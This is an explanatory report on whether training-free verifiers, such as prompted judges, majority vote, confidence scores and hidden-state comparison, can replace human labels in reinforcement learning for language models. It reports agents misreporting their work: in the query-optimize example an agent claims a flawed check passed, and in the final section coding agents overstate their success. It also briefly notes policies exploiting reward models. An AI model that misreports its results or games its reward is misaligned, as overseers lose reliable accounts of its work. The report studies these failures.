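# Training-free verification as a substitute for human-labelled reinforcement-learning data, and its cost and energy claims

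## What human labels do in reinforcement learning, and what is proposed in their place

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a person or a program gives that output a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to make outputs with high rewards more likely. Developers of large language models usually use this method after a model has learned to predict text from a huge collection of documents. At that stage the model writes fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks.

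Much of the reward data used in reinforcement learning starts with people, who compare a model's answers or write down the correct ones. That work is slow and expensive. Some researchers propose that a language model do the scoring instead, without special training for the task. They argue that this training-free verification could replace much of the human data and use less money and energy. Judging the proposal requires knowing what the human data do, because people supply several kinds, and a method that removes one may still depend heavily on the others.

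In this report, the *policy* is the language model that produces the answers and that reinforcement learning may change. A *rollout* is one complete answer or sequence of actions sampled from the policy. A *verifier* is anything that scores a rollout for correctness or quality, whether a person, a program or another model.

### One prompt through RLHF

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. One of the paper's sample prompts is a request for a short story about a bear who visits the beach and makes friends with a seal. A prompt like this has no answer key, so somebody has to read the model's stories and say which is better.

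OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the work, which had three steps. First, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations. Next, the trained model wrote between four and nine answers to a prompt, and a contractor ranked them. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and each pair gives one *preference label*, a record of which of two answers a person judged better. The team used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a second model, the *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.

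Training pushes the reward model to score the preferred answer in each pair higher. For a preferred answer with score $r_w$ and a rejected one with score $r_l$, the loss is $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. The gap between two scores therefore determines the predicted probability that a contractor would prefer one answer to the other. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when the gap is 2.

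In the last step, the policy wrote new answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm made the high-scoring ones more likely. The team also subtracted a penalty from the scores that grows as the policy drifts from the model trained to imitate the demonstrations. Without such a penalty, the policy can learn to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly.

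In that last step of RLHF, the reward model assigns the rewards, and contractors label nothing. Human judgements matter because the reward model learned from a limited set of human comparisons how to score an unlimited number of new answers. Proposals to drop the preference labels would get those scores from a model that was not trained on the comparisons.

Human judgement is hard to replace here. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, describes human verdicts as costly but applicable to any task and closest to the task the designers had in mind. It also notes that these verdicts serve as training data for cheaper verifiers, which is their role in RLHF.

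### One prompt through RLVR

Some prompts have a known correct answer, called the *reference answer*. For example, the policy might have to work out how many rolls a bakery has left after packing 7 boxes of 12 rolls and selling 9 rolls. The reference answer is 75. The policy writes out its working, and a program extracts the final number and compares it with 75. The policy receives a reward only if the two numbers match.

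This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released models. The *Tulu 3* recipe keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a fixed checking function. The function checks only the final answer, so a rollout that reaches the correct answer, 75, by faulty reasoning earns the full reward.

Marking can be more or less strict. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses an exact text match for some questions, software that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions for others, and test cases for programs. For a further group, it uses a language model that reads the question, checks the policy's answer against the reference answer, and replies yes or no. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also includes the verification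 of mathematical theorems.

RLVR eliminates the cost of collecting preference labels, but somebody still has to produce the answer key. The kind of claim made in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), that RLVR eliminates the data-collection cost of RLHF, is therefore too strong if applied to human data in general. *DAPO* (2025), which documents an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, shows how much work an answer key can take. The system's developers gathered mathematics problems from the web and from competition sites, partly by manual annotation. They then had a language model reword the questions so that every answer would be a whole number that a simple program could read. For example, if the original answer had the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, the reworded question asked for $a+b+c$. This produced 17,000 prompts, each paired with an integer answer.

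### How GRPO turns scores into learning

A reward of 1 means little until the algorithm knows what to expect. On an easy question it is routine, and on a hard one it is news. PPO handles this with a value model, which predicts how well the policy will do, but that model is typically about as large as the policy and takes a lot of memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper procedure, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expectation. Each rollout $i$ gets an *advantage*:

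$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of that rollout, $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, and std is the standard deviation, which measures the rewards' spread around their mean. Training makes a rollout's tokens (word pieces) more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from changing any token's probability.

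Suppose the policy answers the bakery question four times, giving 75, 84, 93 and 65. Only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. The table shows this group and a few others.

| Rewards of four rollouts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
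|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.51, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.5025 | 0.0043 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

When all four rewards are equal, every rollout is at the mean and every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) explains.) Zero advantages give a zero gradient, so the policy learns nothing from the four answers. This happens often. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, a group of four will be all right or all wrong about 66% of the time.

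*DAPO* deals with this by discarding such groups and sampling more. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) derives that a policy with success rate $p$ on a prompt needs an expected $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$ rollouts to produce both a success and a failure. That is 3 rollouts at a success rate of 50%, about 10 at 10%, and about 100 at 1%.

The formula also determines which verifier mistakes matter, because only differences within a group count. *DAPO* rewards a correct answer with 1 and a wrong one with −1, which gives the same advantages as 1 and 0. A verifier that overrates every rollout by the same amount therefore does no harm, but one that passes 84 and fails 75 gives the policy the full +1.73 push towards a wrong answer.

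The last row of the table shows a more worrying case for graded scores, in which a verifier gives one rollout 0.51 and the others 0.50. These scores barely differ, but dividing by their tiny standard deviation produces the same advantages as one clear pass and three clear fails. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related bias with right-or-wrong rewards, where questions that nearly all rollouts get right, or nearly all get wrong, receive larger advantages.

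GRPO does not specify where rewards come from. *DeepSeekMath* used a trained reward model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) assigns rewards of 1 or 0 by comparing each answer with the reference answer. *CPMobius* (2026) notes that where no reference answer exists, the answer that most rollouts agree on can take its place. A training-free verifier would be another way to supply the rewards.

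### What people supply

Claims about replacing "human data" can refer to any of five things:

- **Demonstrations** are answers that people write for the model to imitate.
- **Preference labels** record which of two answers a person judged better. A model can also supply them in a person's place.
- **Reference answers** are the answer keys of RLVR. *Tulu 3* used roughly 30,000 prompts with such ground truth.
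- **Prompts** are the questions and tasks themselves. Most of those behind InstructGPT came from OpenAI's customers, though contractors had to write the earliest ones because customers rarely submitted instructions of the right kind.
- **Rubrics and tests** are written standards for an answer. The *Tulu 3* team had a checking function for each type of constraint that a prompt might impose. For a verifier of coding work, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, split correctness into three criteria: whether the work meets every requirement, whether the output has the expected format, and whether the logs are free of errors.

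The cost of ranking answers grows with the number of prompts, because a contractor has to rank a new set of answers for each one, while a single rubric can serve thousands of prompts. A method that replaces labels with a rubric may therefore save a great deal of labour while still depending on a person's judgement of what counts as good.

Methods described as needing no human preferences or labels can still depend on other data. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, propose alignment "without explicit human preferences". Their method needs no preference labels, but it learns its reward model from demonstrations. *DE-Venus* (2026), a framework for RLVR with little data, separates training where only some prompts have reference answers from "label-free" training, where none do but which still starts from a collection of prompts.

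### Two meanings of "training-free"

A *training-free verifier* is a model that has not been trained for the verifying task. It is usually a general-purpose language model prompted to give a score. Kwok and colleagues, for example, use Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for much of their work. Such models have already been trained for general use, and that training may well have included human labels.

The other meaning concerns the policy. A *frozen-policy method* improves answers without changing the policy's weights, for example by sampling several answers and keeping the one that scores highest. The two properties are independent:

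| | Policy's weights stay fixed | Policy's weights change |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier needed no training** | A general-purpose model picks the best of several answers | GRPO with a general-purpose model's scores; RLVR with answer matching |
| **Verifier needed training** | A reward model picks the best of several answers | RLHF |

Kwok and colleagues use one verifier in both cells of the top row. They use it to choose among finished attempts at a task and, separately, to supply part of the reward in a GRPO run that updates the weights of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. A method that freezes the policy can still require training. Sharma, Mehta and Raina (2025), in *RLHF*, describe Align-Pro, which leaves the large model unchanged but trains a small separate model to rewrite its prompts.

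Reinforcement learning can take a lot of computation even when the verifier needs no training. The checking functions in *Tulu 3* needed no training, but reinforcement learning took 65 hours on 8 graphics processors (520 processor-hours) for the smallest model, which has 8 billion parameters, and 46 hours on 256 processors (nearly 11,800 processor-hours) for the largest. Training the 8-billion-parameter reward model took 72 processor-hours. Although the checking functions had replaced it as the source of rewards, the team still trained it to use as the starting point for PPO's value model.

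### The claim in three links

The case for training-free verification is a chain, and each link needs its own evidence.

1. **The automatic score tracks quality.** Better answers have to get higher scores, at least most of the time. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe a verifier's failures by two rates: how often it accepts a wrong answer and how often it rejects a right one.
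2. **The score can stand in for human data.** An accurate verifier does not settle this, since it may work alongside the human data. In the GRPO run by Kwok and colleagues, the verifier's score joins a reward for the correct final answer and another for the right format. The reference answers stay, so the run cannot show that training would succeed without them. Training also puts a verifier under pressure that mere selection does not, because the policy keeps changing towards whatever scores well, including answers that the verifier overrates.
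3. **The whole process costs less money and energy.** The bill has to include the rollouts, the verifier's own computation, the weight updates and whatever human work remains. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) compares training on ready-made plans with training on a verifier's rewards, and finds that in theory the verifier moves computing cost from the making of the dataset to the training run. The verifier's share can be large. In the standard setting that Kwok and colleagues use for choosing between attempts at coding tasks, the verifier scores each pair eight times on each of three criteria, which makes 24 evaluations for a single comparison.

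## How a model scores answers without being trained to verify

The case for training-free verification starts from the premise that better answers get higher scores. Researchers have four main ways to produce a score without training a verifier. They can prompt a language model to judge the answer, count how many rollouts reach the same answer, measure the policy's confidence from its token probabilities, or compare a rollout with examples whose correctness they already know.

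| Method | What goes in | What it computes | Checked answers it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | A question, one or two answers and usually a rubric | A verdict or score | None |
| Majority vote | Many rollouts for one question | The most common final answer | None |
| Confidence | The policy's token probabilities | How strongly the policy favoured some tokens over others | None |
| Comparison with examples | A rollout and some labelled examples | How the rollout relates to those examples | From a few to many thousands |

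### A prompted judge

The simplest verifier is a general-purpose language model prompted to decide whether an answer is correct. For the bakery question, the verifier might receive a rollout that ends in 84 and output "False". It does not receive the reference answer, 75, so it has to work out that the rollout failed to subtract the 9 rolls the bakery sold.

A one-word verdict discards information. Before a language model produces a word, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A judge that narrowly favours "True" therefore gives the same reply as one that is almost certain. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) describes a score that keeps the probabilities. It adds up the probability of the common spellings of "True", does the same for "False", and computes the share that belongs to "True":

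$$c = \frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}$$

If the spellings of "True" have a combined probability of 60% and those of "False" have 20%, the score is 0.75.

Judges that grade on a scale lose information in the same way. A judge that rates attempts from 1 to 5 will give many of them the same rating, which doesn't help to choose between them. Kwok and colleagues found that their discrete judge tied in 26.7% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of 89 tasks that an AI agent carries out through the command line.

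### Using the whole distribution of scores

LLM-as-a-Verifier, the method that Kwok and colleagues propose, avoids these ties by averaging all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that a verifier produces the following probabilities for two attempts at a task:

| | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Discrete score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 5 | 4.50 |
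| Attempt B | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 5 | 4.25 |

A discrete judge rates attempts A and B both 5, because 5 is the most likely score for each. The expected score for A is 0.1 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.5. The expected score for B is 4.25, so A ranks higher.

In the full method, the verifier reads the task, two attempts and one criterion, analyses both attempts, and then writes a score for each. The scale has 20 levels, with letters in place of numbers so that software can read a probability for each level. The verifier does this several times for each criterion. Evaluation number $k$ on criterion $c$ gives the attempt an expected score $e_{c,k}$, and the attempt's reward $R$ is the average of all these scores:

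$$e_{c,k} = \sum_{g=1}^{G} \phi_g\, q_{c,k}(g), \qquad R(x,\tau) = \operatorname{mean}(e_{1,1}, \dots, e_{C,K})$$

Here $G$ is the number of score levels, $q_{c,k}(g)$ is the probability the verifier assigns to level $g$, and $\phi_g$ is the numeric value of that level's letter. The reward for an attempt $\tau$ at a task $x$ is averaged over $C$ criteria, with $K$ repetitions of each.

To compare two attempts, the method rescales their rewards to run from 0 to 1 and computes a preference:

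$$P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(x,\tau_i) - R(x,\tau_j))}}$$

RLHF applies this formula to reward-model scores. In the example, 4.5 and 4.25 are rescaled to 0.875 and 0.8125, and the gap of 0.0625 gives a preference of 51.6% for attempt A. Two rescaled rewards can differ by at most 1, so the preference always lies between about 27% and 73%, even when the verifier gives one attempt the highest possible score and the other the lowest. The preference is useful for adding up wins over many comparisons, but it is not the probability that an attempt is correct.

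When there are more than two attempts, the method runs a tournament. It first arranges the attempts in a random ring and compares each one with its two neighbours. Every attempt appears once in the first position and once in the second, which cancels any tendency to favour one position. The method then compares the leaders with all the other attempts and picks the one with the highest average preference. With 20 attempts per task and five leaders, this raised success on Terminal-Bench V2 from 52.6% to 66.3%. Comparing every pair raised it to 67.4%, but took more calls to the verifier.

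Kwok and colleagues also measured what each part of the scoring contributes. They paired successful and failed attempts at the same Terminal-Bench task and counted how often the verifier scored the successful one higher, which guessing would do half the time.

| Change to the verifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 20 score tokens instead of 1 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Evaluating 16 times instead of once | 74.7% | 77.5% |
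| Combining three criteria instead of using one | 75.2% to 76.4% | 78.3% |

Each change helps by a few points, but even the best of these settings ranks more than one pair in five wrongly.

The method also needs token probabilities, which the public interfaces for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 do not provide. Kwok and colleagues instead had GPT-5.5 write an analysis and passed it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose probabilities they could read. With one evaluation per pair, this workaround was right 80.1% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the whole-number scores GPT-5.5 gave directly.

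### When a tie is better than a guess

Kwok and colleagues illustrate the method with a Terminal-Bench task called query-optimize, in which an agent has to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. In the successful attempt, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output directly with the new query's. In the failed attempt, the agent gave up waiting, ran the original query on a modified copy of the database, and compared that output with the new query's output from the unmodified database. It reported that its check had passed, but its query failed the benchmark's hidden test.

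Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the flawed check in its written analysis but treated it as a minor weakness. Over 100 evaluations of this pair, the scoring methods gave these results:

| Scoring method | Successful attempt higher | Tie | Failed attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete score, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected score, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

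The discrete judge tied on 88 of the 100 pairs of attempts and chose correctly on the other 12. The 20-level verifier chose correctly on 77 pairs and incorrectly on 23. Breaking the judge's ties with a coin would give about 56 correct choices, so the verifier is clearly better for somebody who has to submit one of the two attempts.

Ties have a different effect in training, because equal scores produce no update under GRPO. In a group containing only these two attempts, any gap in their scores would produce advantages of +1 and −1. Each of the verifier's 23 mistakes would therefore move the policy towards the failed attempt as strongly as a correct ranking would move it towards the successful one. The verifier's correct rankings still outnumber its mistakes by 54, compared with 12 for the judge. On a task where the verifier is wrong more often than right, its finer scores would do more harm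 than the judge's ties, which produce no update.

Averaging repeated evaluations would help on this pair, because the verifier usually ranks it correctly. Averaging $K$ independent evaluations divides the variance of the score by $K$. Suppose the successful attempt scores 0.05 higher on average, and the gap is normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. One evaluation then ranks the pair correctly about 69% of the time. Averaging 16 evaluations reduces the standard deviation to 0.025 and raises the accuracy to about 98%.

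If the verifier keeps missing the same error and scores the failed attempt 0.05 higher on average, a single evaluation ranks the two attempts correctly about 31% of the time, and the average of 16 does so only about 2% of the time. Averaging reduces the random variation that sometimes produced the correct ranking, but it doesn't reduce the bias that all the evaluations share.

The Terminal-Bench results suggest that bias shared across evaluations causes most of the remaining mistakes. Increasing the number of evaluations from one to 16 reduced the error rate from 25.3% to 22.5%, removing about a ninth of the errors. If the mistakes had been independent noise, most of them should have disappeared. Kwok and colleagues attribute the diminishing returns to correlated biases on harder examples. Separate criteria can help where repetition does not, because a question about error logs may expose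 a fault that a question about the output format misses.

### What selection gains

The most direct use of a verifier is best-of-N selection, which means sampling N answers and keeping the one with the highest score. The starting point is *pass@1*, the success rate of a single attempt. The upper limit is the *oracle score*, the success rate that selection would reach if the verifier always picked a correct answer when one was present. The share of the available gain that a verifier recovers is

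$$\frac{\text{score after selection} - \text{pass@1}}{\text{oracle score} - \text{pass@1}}$$

The table applies this to the results of Kwok and colleagues. MedAgentBench is a set of medical tasks in a simulated patient-records system.

| Benchmark | Attempts per task | Pass@1 | After selection | Oracle score | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
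| SWE-Bench Verified | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
| MedAgentBench | 5 | 70.2% | 73.3% | – | – |

These gains are real, but on the two coding benchmarks they are less than half of the possible improvement. They are also measured on few tasks. Terminal-Bench V2 has 89, so an increase of 3.4 percentage points means about three more solved tasks, while a perfect verifier would have added eight.

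SWE-Bench Verified consists of 500 real software issues, each requiring a change to existing code. The attempts came from three models, and the pass@1 figure is their average. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the three, solved 76.8% on its own. Someone with access to that model would therefore gain only 1.4 points, or seven issues, from sampling the other two and running the verifier.

The benchmark also has known faults. Epoch AI (2026) reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. A verifier can therefore select correct code and still lose a point, which makes small differences on this benchmark hard to interpret. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training.

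Selection improved accuracy more on competition mathematics. Accuracy rose from 71.5% to 90.0% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 52.0% to 73.3% on HMMT, another competition set. An ordinary prompted judge, which scored each answer separately, reached 83.3% on AIME and 63.5% on HMMT. More than half of the improvement came from using any judge to choose between the samples, and the rest came from the more elaborate method.

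The scores are less informative as a measure of progress within a single attempt. Kwok and colleagues scored coding attempts after each step and computed the rank correlation between the score and the step number, where 1 means that the score rises at every step. The correlation was 0.85 for successful attempts and 0.77 for failed ones. Because the score rises almost as steadily in failed attempts, a rising score is weak evidence that an attempt will succeed.

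### Untrained verifiers against trained ones

Selection results show that a verifier is useful, but not whether it can replace one trained on labels. Kwok and colleagues compare the two directly in a robotics test that uses 500 pairs of videos from a benchmark called RoboRewardBench. Both videos in a pair show a robot following the same instruction, and the verifier has to pick the one in which the robot made more progress.

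| Verifier | Robotics training data | Correct preferences |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, with Qwen 3.6 35B | None | 87.4% |
| RoboReward-8B | About 45,000 episodes | 81.4% |
| Robometer-4B | About 1 million comparisons | 78.8% |
| Discrete judge, with the same Qwen model | None | 70.8% |

This is good evidence that a general-purpose model does not need a large set of labelled robot data, at least to rank pairs of videos. The scoring method mattered a lot, since the same model did worse than both trained verifiers when it acted as a discrete judge.

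However, the result does not isolate the value of labels, because the untrained verifier has 35 billion parameters, while the trained ones have 8 billion and 4 billion. The untrained verifier also averaged eight evaluations per pair. With only one, it scored 81.5%, practically the same as RoboReward-8B. In a separate test, in which the models predicted human ratings, applying the expected-score method with eight repetitions to RoboReward-8B reduced its average error from 1.11 to 0.72. The new scoring method can therefore improve a trained model too, and a fairer comparison on pairs would give the trained models the same number of repetitions.

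Older results favour training a verifier over prompting one. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained language models to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution was correct, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. One version wrote out its reasoning first and averaged the probability over 32 attempts. On grade-school mathematics problems, using this verifier to select answers raised the share of correct answers from 73% to 93.4%. The trained verifiers outperformed a prompted judge, although for the mathematics tasks that judge was Gemini 1.0 Pro, now several generations old.

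More recently, *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) also reports that even small models check their own solutions much more accurately after training for that task, and that they become better at judging another model's solutions. The robotics result therefore shows that a large general-purpose model can beat smaller specialised ones, but not that verification training has stopped being useful.

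### Majority vote

Majority voting needs no judge. It samples several rollouts for the same question and keeps the most common final answer. Suppose eight rollouts for the bakery question give 75 three times, 84 twice, and 93, 65 and 63 once each. The vote selects the correct answer, 75, even though five of the rollouts are wrong, because the wrong ones are split among four answers.

The method fails when the policy makes one particular mistake more often than it answers correctly. If it leaves out the sale more often than it does the sum correctly, 84 wins the vote, and sampling more rollouts makes that more certain. The vote also needs short answers that a program can extract and compare. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) note in *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* that voting is therefore hard to use for program code or dialogue, where two good answers rarely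 match word for word.

*CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the benefit of majority voting varies. The study sampled 64 solutions per problem from Nemotron-1.5B, a small model trained for reasoning. On the 2024 AIME problems, a single solution was right 45.0% of the time on average, and the majority answer was right 56.7% of the time. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, voting raised accuracy only from 41.9% to 44.4%. At least one of the 64 solutions was correct for 83.8% of the GPQA questions, so the right option often appeared but lost the vote. The 83.8% figure overstates the model's ability, though, because GPQA is multiple choice and 64 attempts will often include the right option by luck.

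### Confidence

A confidence score uses the probabilities that the policy computed while writing a rollout. *Self-certainty* measures how far those probabilities are from a uniform distribution, in which every token in the vocabulary would be equally likely. For a rollout $y$ of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, it is

$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\bigl(V\,p(j \mid x, y_{<i})\bigr)$$

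Here $p(j \mid x, y_{<i})$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $i$, given the prompt $x$ and the preceding tokens $y_{<i}$. The formula averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, over all positions in the rollout.

With a vocabulary of four tokens, self-certainty at a position is 0 if each token has a probability of 25%. It is about 0.43 (using natural logarithms) if one token has 70% and the others 10% each, and about 2.08 if one has 97% and the others 1% each.

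This calculation does not check whether the answer is right. If the policy writes "7 × 12 = 84, so 84 rolls are left" with high confidence in each token, self-certainty will be high. The score is useful only to the extent that the policy is less confident when it is wrong.

Using a model's confidence to choose among its answers can work better or worse than a simple majority vote, depending on the model. Liang and colleagues tested DeepConf, which uses confidence to filter and rank rollouts, on the 2025 AIME problems. With an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, DeepConf scored 86.7%, compared with 83.3% for the majority vote. With Nemotron-1.5B, it scored 30.0%, below the vote's 36.7%.

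Confidence can also become less reliable as a model becomes more capable. A model is *well calibrated* if its answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, and likewise for other levels. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. They sorted predictions into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. With tuning and the usual chat format, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 67.7% to 73.0%, but its average gap grew from 4 to 24 percentage points.

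Poor calibration does not necessarily spoil best-of-N selection. If a model adds the same 20 points to its confidence in every rollout, the highest-scoring rollout stays the same. Selection fails when the excess confidence is greater for wrong answers than for right ones. If a system instead accepts every answer above a fixed threshold, even a uniform excess will let more wrong answers through.

### Comparison with solved examples

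A model's confidence depends entirely on what it has already learned, so it can be unreliable in an unfamiliar field. ReFeri, a method by Lee and colleagues, adds outside information. It assumes that the prompt already contains a few questions with correct answers and reuses them to score the new rollouts.

The score has two parts. The *forward score* is the average log-probability of the rollout's tokens when the examples are in the prompt. It is high if the rollout is a likely continuation of the pattern that the examples set. The *backward penalty* uses the example most similar to the new question. ReFeri removes that example from the set, puts the new question and rollout in its place, and measures how much the resulting prompt raises the log-probability of the removed example's correct answer, compared with seeing its question alone. The final score is

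$$S = S_{\text{forward}} - S_{\text{backward}}$$

Suppose one rollout has a forward score of −0.30 and a backward penalty of 0.40, while another has −0.35 and 0.10. Their final scores are −0.70 and −0.45, so ReFeri selects the second rollout even though the first has the higher forward score.

The method penalises a rollout for making a correct example more likely. Lee and colleagues interpret a large penalty as a sign that the rollout copies the surface features of the examples instead of reasoning about the new question. They acknowledge that a large penalty can also reflect sound reasoning that applies to both the example and the new question, in which case the method penalises a good answer.

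The theoretical argument for the subtraction is also limited. It comes from Bayes' rule, but the exact forward and backward terms combine to give the model's direct probability for the rollout, which Lee and colleagues consider unreliable. ReFeri's score differs from that probability because it averages over tokens and uses only one example for the penalty, so support for the method has to come from its results.

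Across three policies and seven benchmarks, with five rollouts per question, ReFeri improved average accuracy by 8.2% relative to choosing at random and by 2.6% relative to self-certainty, the strongest alternative. The table gives the average accuracy for each policy.

| Policy | Random choice | Self-certainty | ReFeri |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.4% | 69.6% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.1% | 62.2% | 63.9% |
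| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 43.4% | 50.0% | 51.3% |

ReFeri's average scores beat self-certainty's by a fairly consistent 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points, though self-certainty did slightly better for LLaMA on mathematics problems. A 1-billion-parameter model could compute the ReFeri scores almost as well as the 8-billion-parameter model used for these figures. The method needs little human input, but its examples still need correct answers.

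### Comparison with hidden states

CLUE, a method by Liang and colleagues, compares the policy's internal activity on a problem with its activity on earlier ones. As a language model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*. CLUE subtracts the hidden states at the beginning of the policy's reasoning from those at the end to measure how the reasoning changed them.

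Before it can judge anything, CLUE needs rollouts that somebody or something has already marked. Liang and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each of a large set of mathematics problems, marked them with a rule-based program, and selected 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect ones. They averaged the differences within each group to get a success centre, $V_{\text{succ}}$, and a failure centre, $V_{\text{fail}}$. CLUE then classifies a new rollout by whichever centre is closer, using the distance

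$$d(A,B) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lVert a_l - b_l\rVert_2$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, and $a_l$ and $b_l$ are the lists of numbers for layer $l$. Take a model with one layer and two numbers per hidden state. If the success centre is (2, 1), the failure centre is (0, 3) and the new rollout's difference is (1.5, 1.5), the distances are about 0.71 and 2.12, so CLUE classifies the rollout as correct. To choose among several rollouts, it ranks them by their distance from the success centre.

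On the 2024 AIME problems, CLUE classified 80.9% of Nemotron-1.5B's solutions correctly, compared with 58.6% for GPT-4o prompted as a judge. For the stronger Polaris-4B model, CLUE classified 81.1% correctly and GPT-4o 80.1%. Polaris solves about 79% of these problems, so a verifier that accepted every solution would be nearly as accurate as either. The rejection rates for wrong solutions are more informative, at 51.3% for CLUE and 63.1% for GPT-4o. On the 2025 problems, CLUE rejected 70.1% of Polaris's wrong solutions, while GPT-4o rejected only 34.4%.

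The selection results are also mixed. A majority vote among the 16 of 64 Nemotron solutions that CLUE ranked highest was correct on 70.0% of the 2024 problems, compared with 56.7% for a vote among all 64. That is a difference of four problems out of the competition's 30. On GPQA, the Polaris solution that CLUE ranked highest was correct 52.5% of the time, slightly less often than one chosen at random (55.2%).

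CLUE's performance also depends on how the policy learned to reason. Liang and colleagues found that CLUE worked well for two models trained by reinforcement learning but hardly improved on majority vote for two models trained to imitate correct solutions. They suggest that reinforcement learning separates correct and incorrect reasoning internally because it rewards one and penalises the other. If so, this training-free verifier benefits from reference answers twice, in the policy's earlier training and when CLUE builds the two centres.

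A small amount of training makes little difference to the labels required. In *HSRM*, Li and Zhu (2026) train a verifier with about 2 million parameters on hidden states. It learns from 64 solutions per problem, each labelled by whether its final answer is correct, which is the same kind of information CLUE uses. It matched or beat a text-based verifier with 55 million parameters in 15 of 16 tests, though a 7-billion-parameter verifier did better on the hardest problems. Avoiding the training of such a small model does little to replace human-checked data, because both methods need an answer key that people have to supply.

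### When models misjudge their own answers

Several studies from 2026 tested whether a model can assess its own work, which is harder than most of the conditions above. Kwok and colleagues used a separate verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to score attempts by GPT-5.5. A model that scores its own answer may repeat the same mistake in its verdict.

Coding agents tend to be too optimistic about their results. In tests reported in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), GPT-5.2 Codex succeeded on 35% of its tasks, Gemini 3 Pro on 22% and Claude Opus 4.5 on 27%, and all three overestimated their chances of success. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that worked in business-management software and almost always reported success, whether its solution was good, poor or wrong. The agent took a run without errors as sufficient evidence of success, but the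 software usually gave no warning when the code ran and made a bad business decision.

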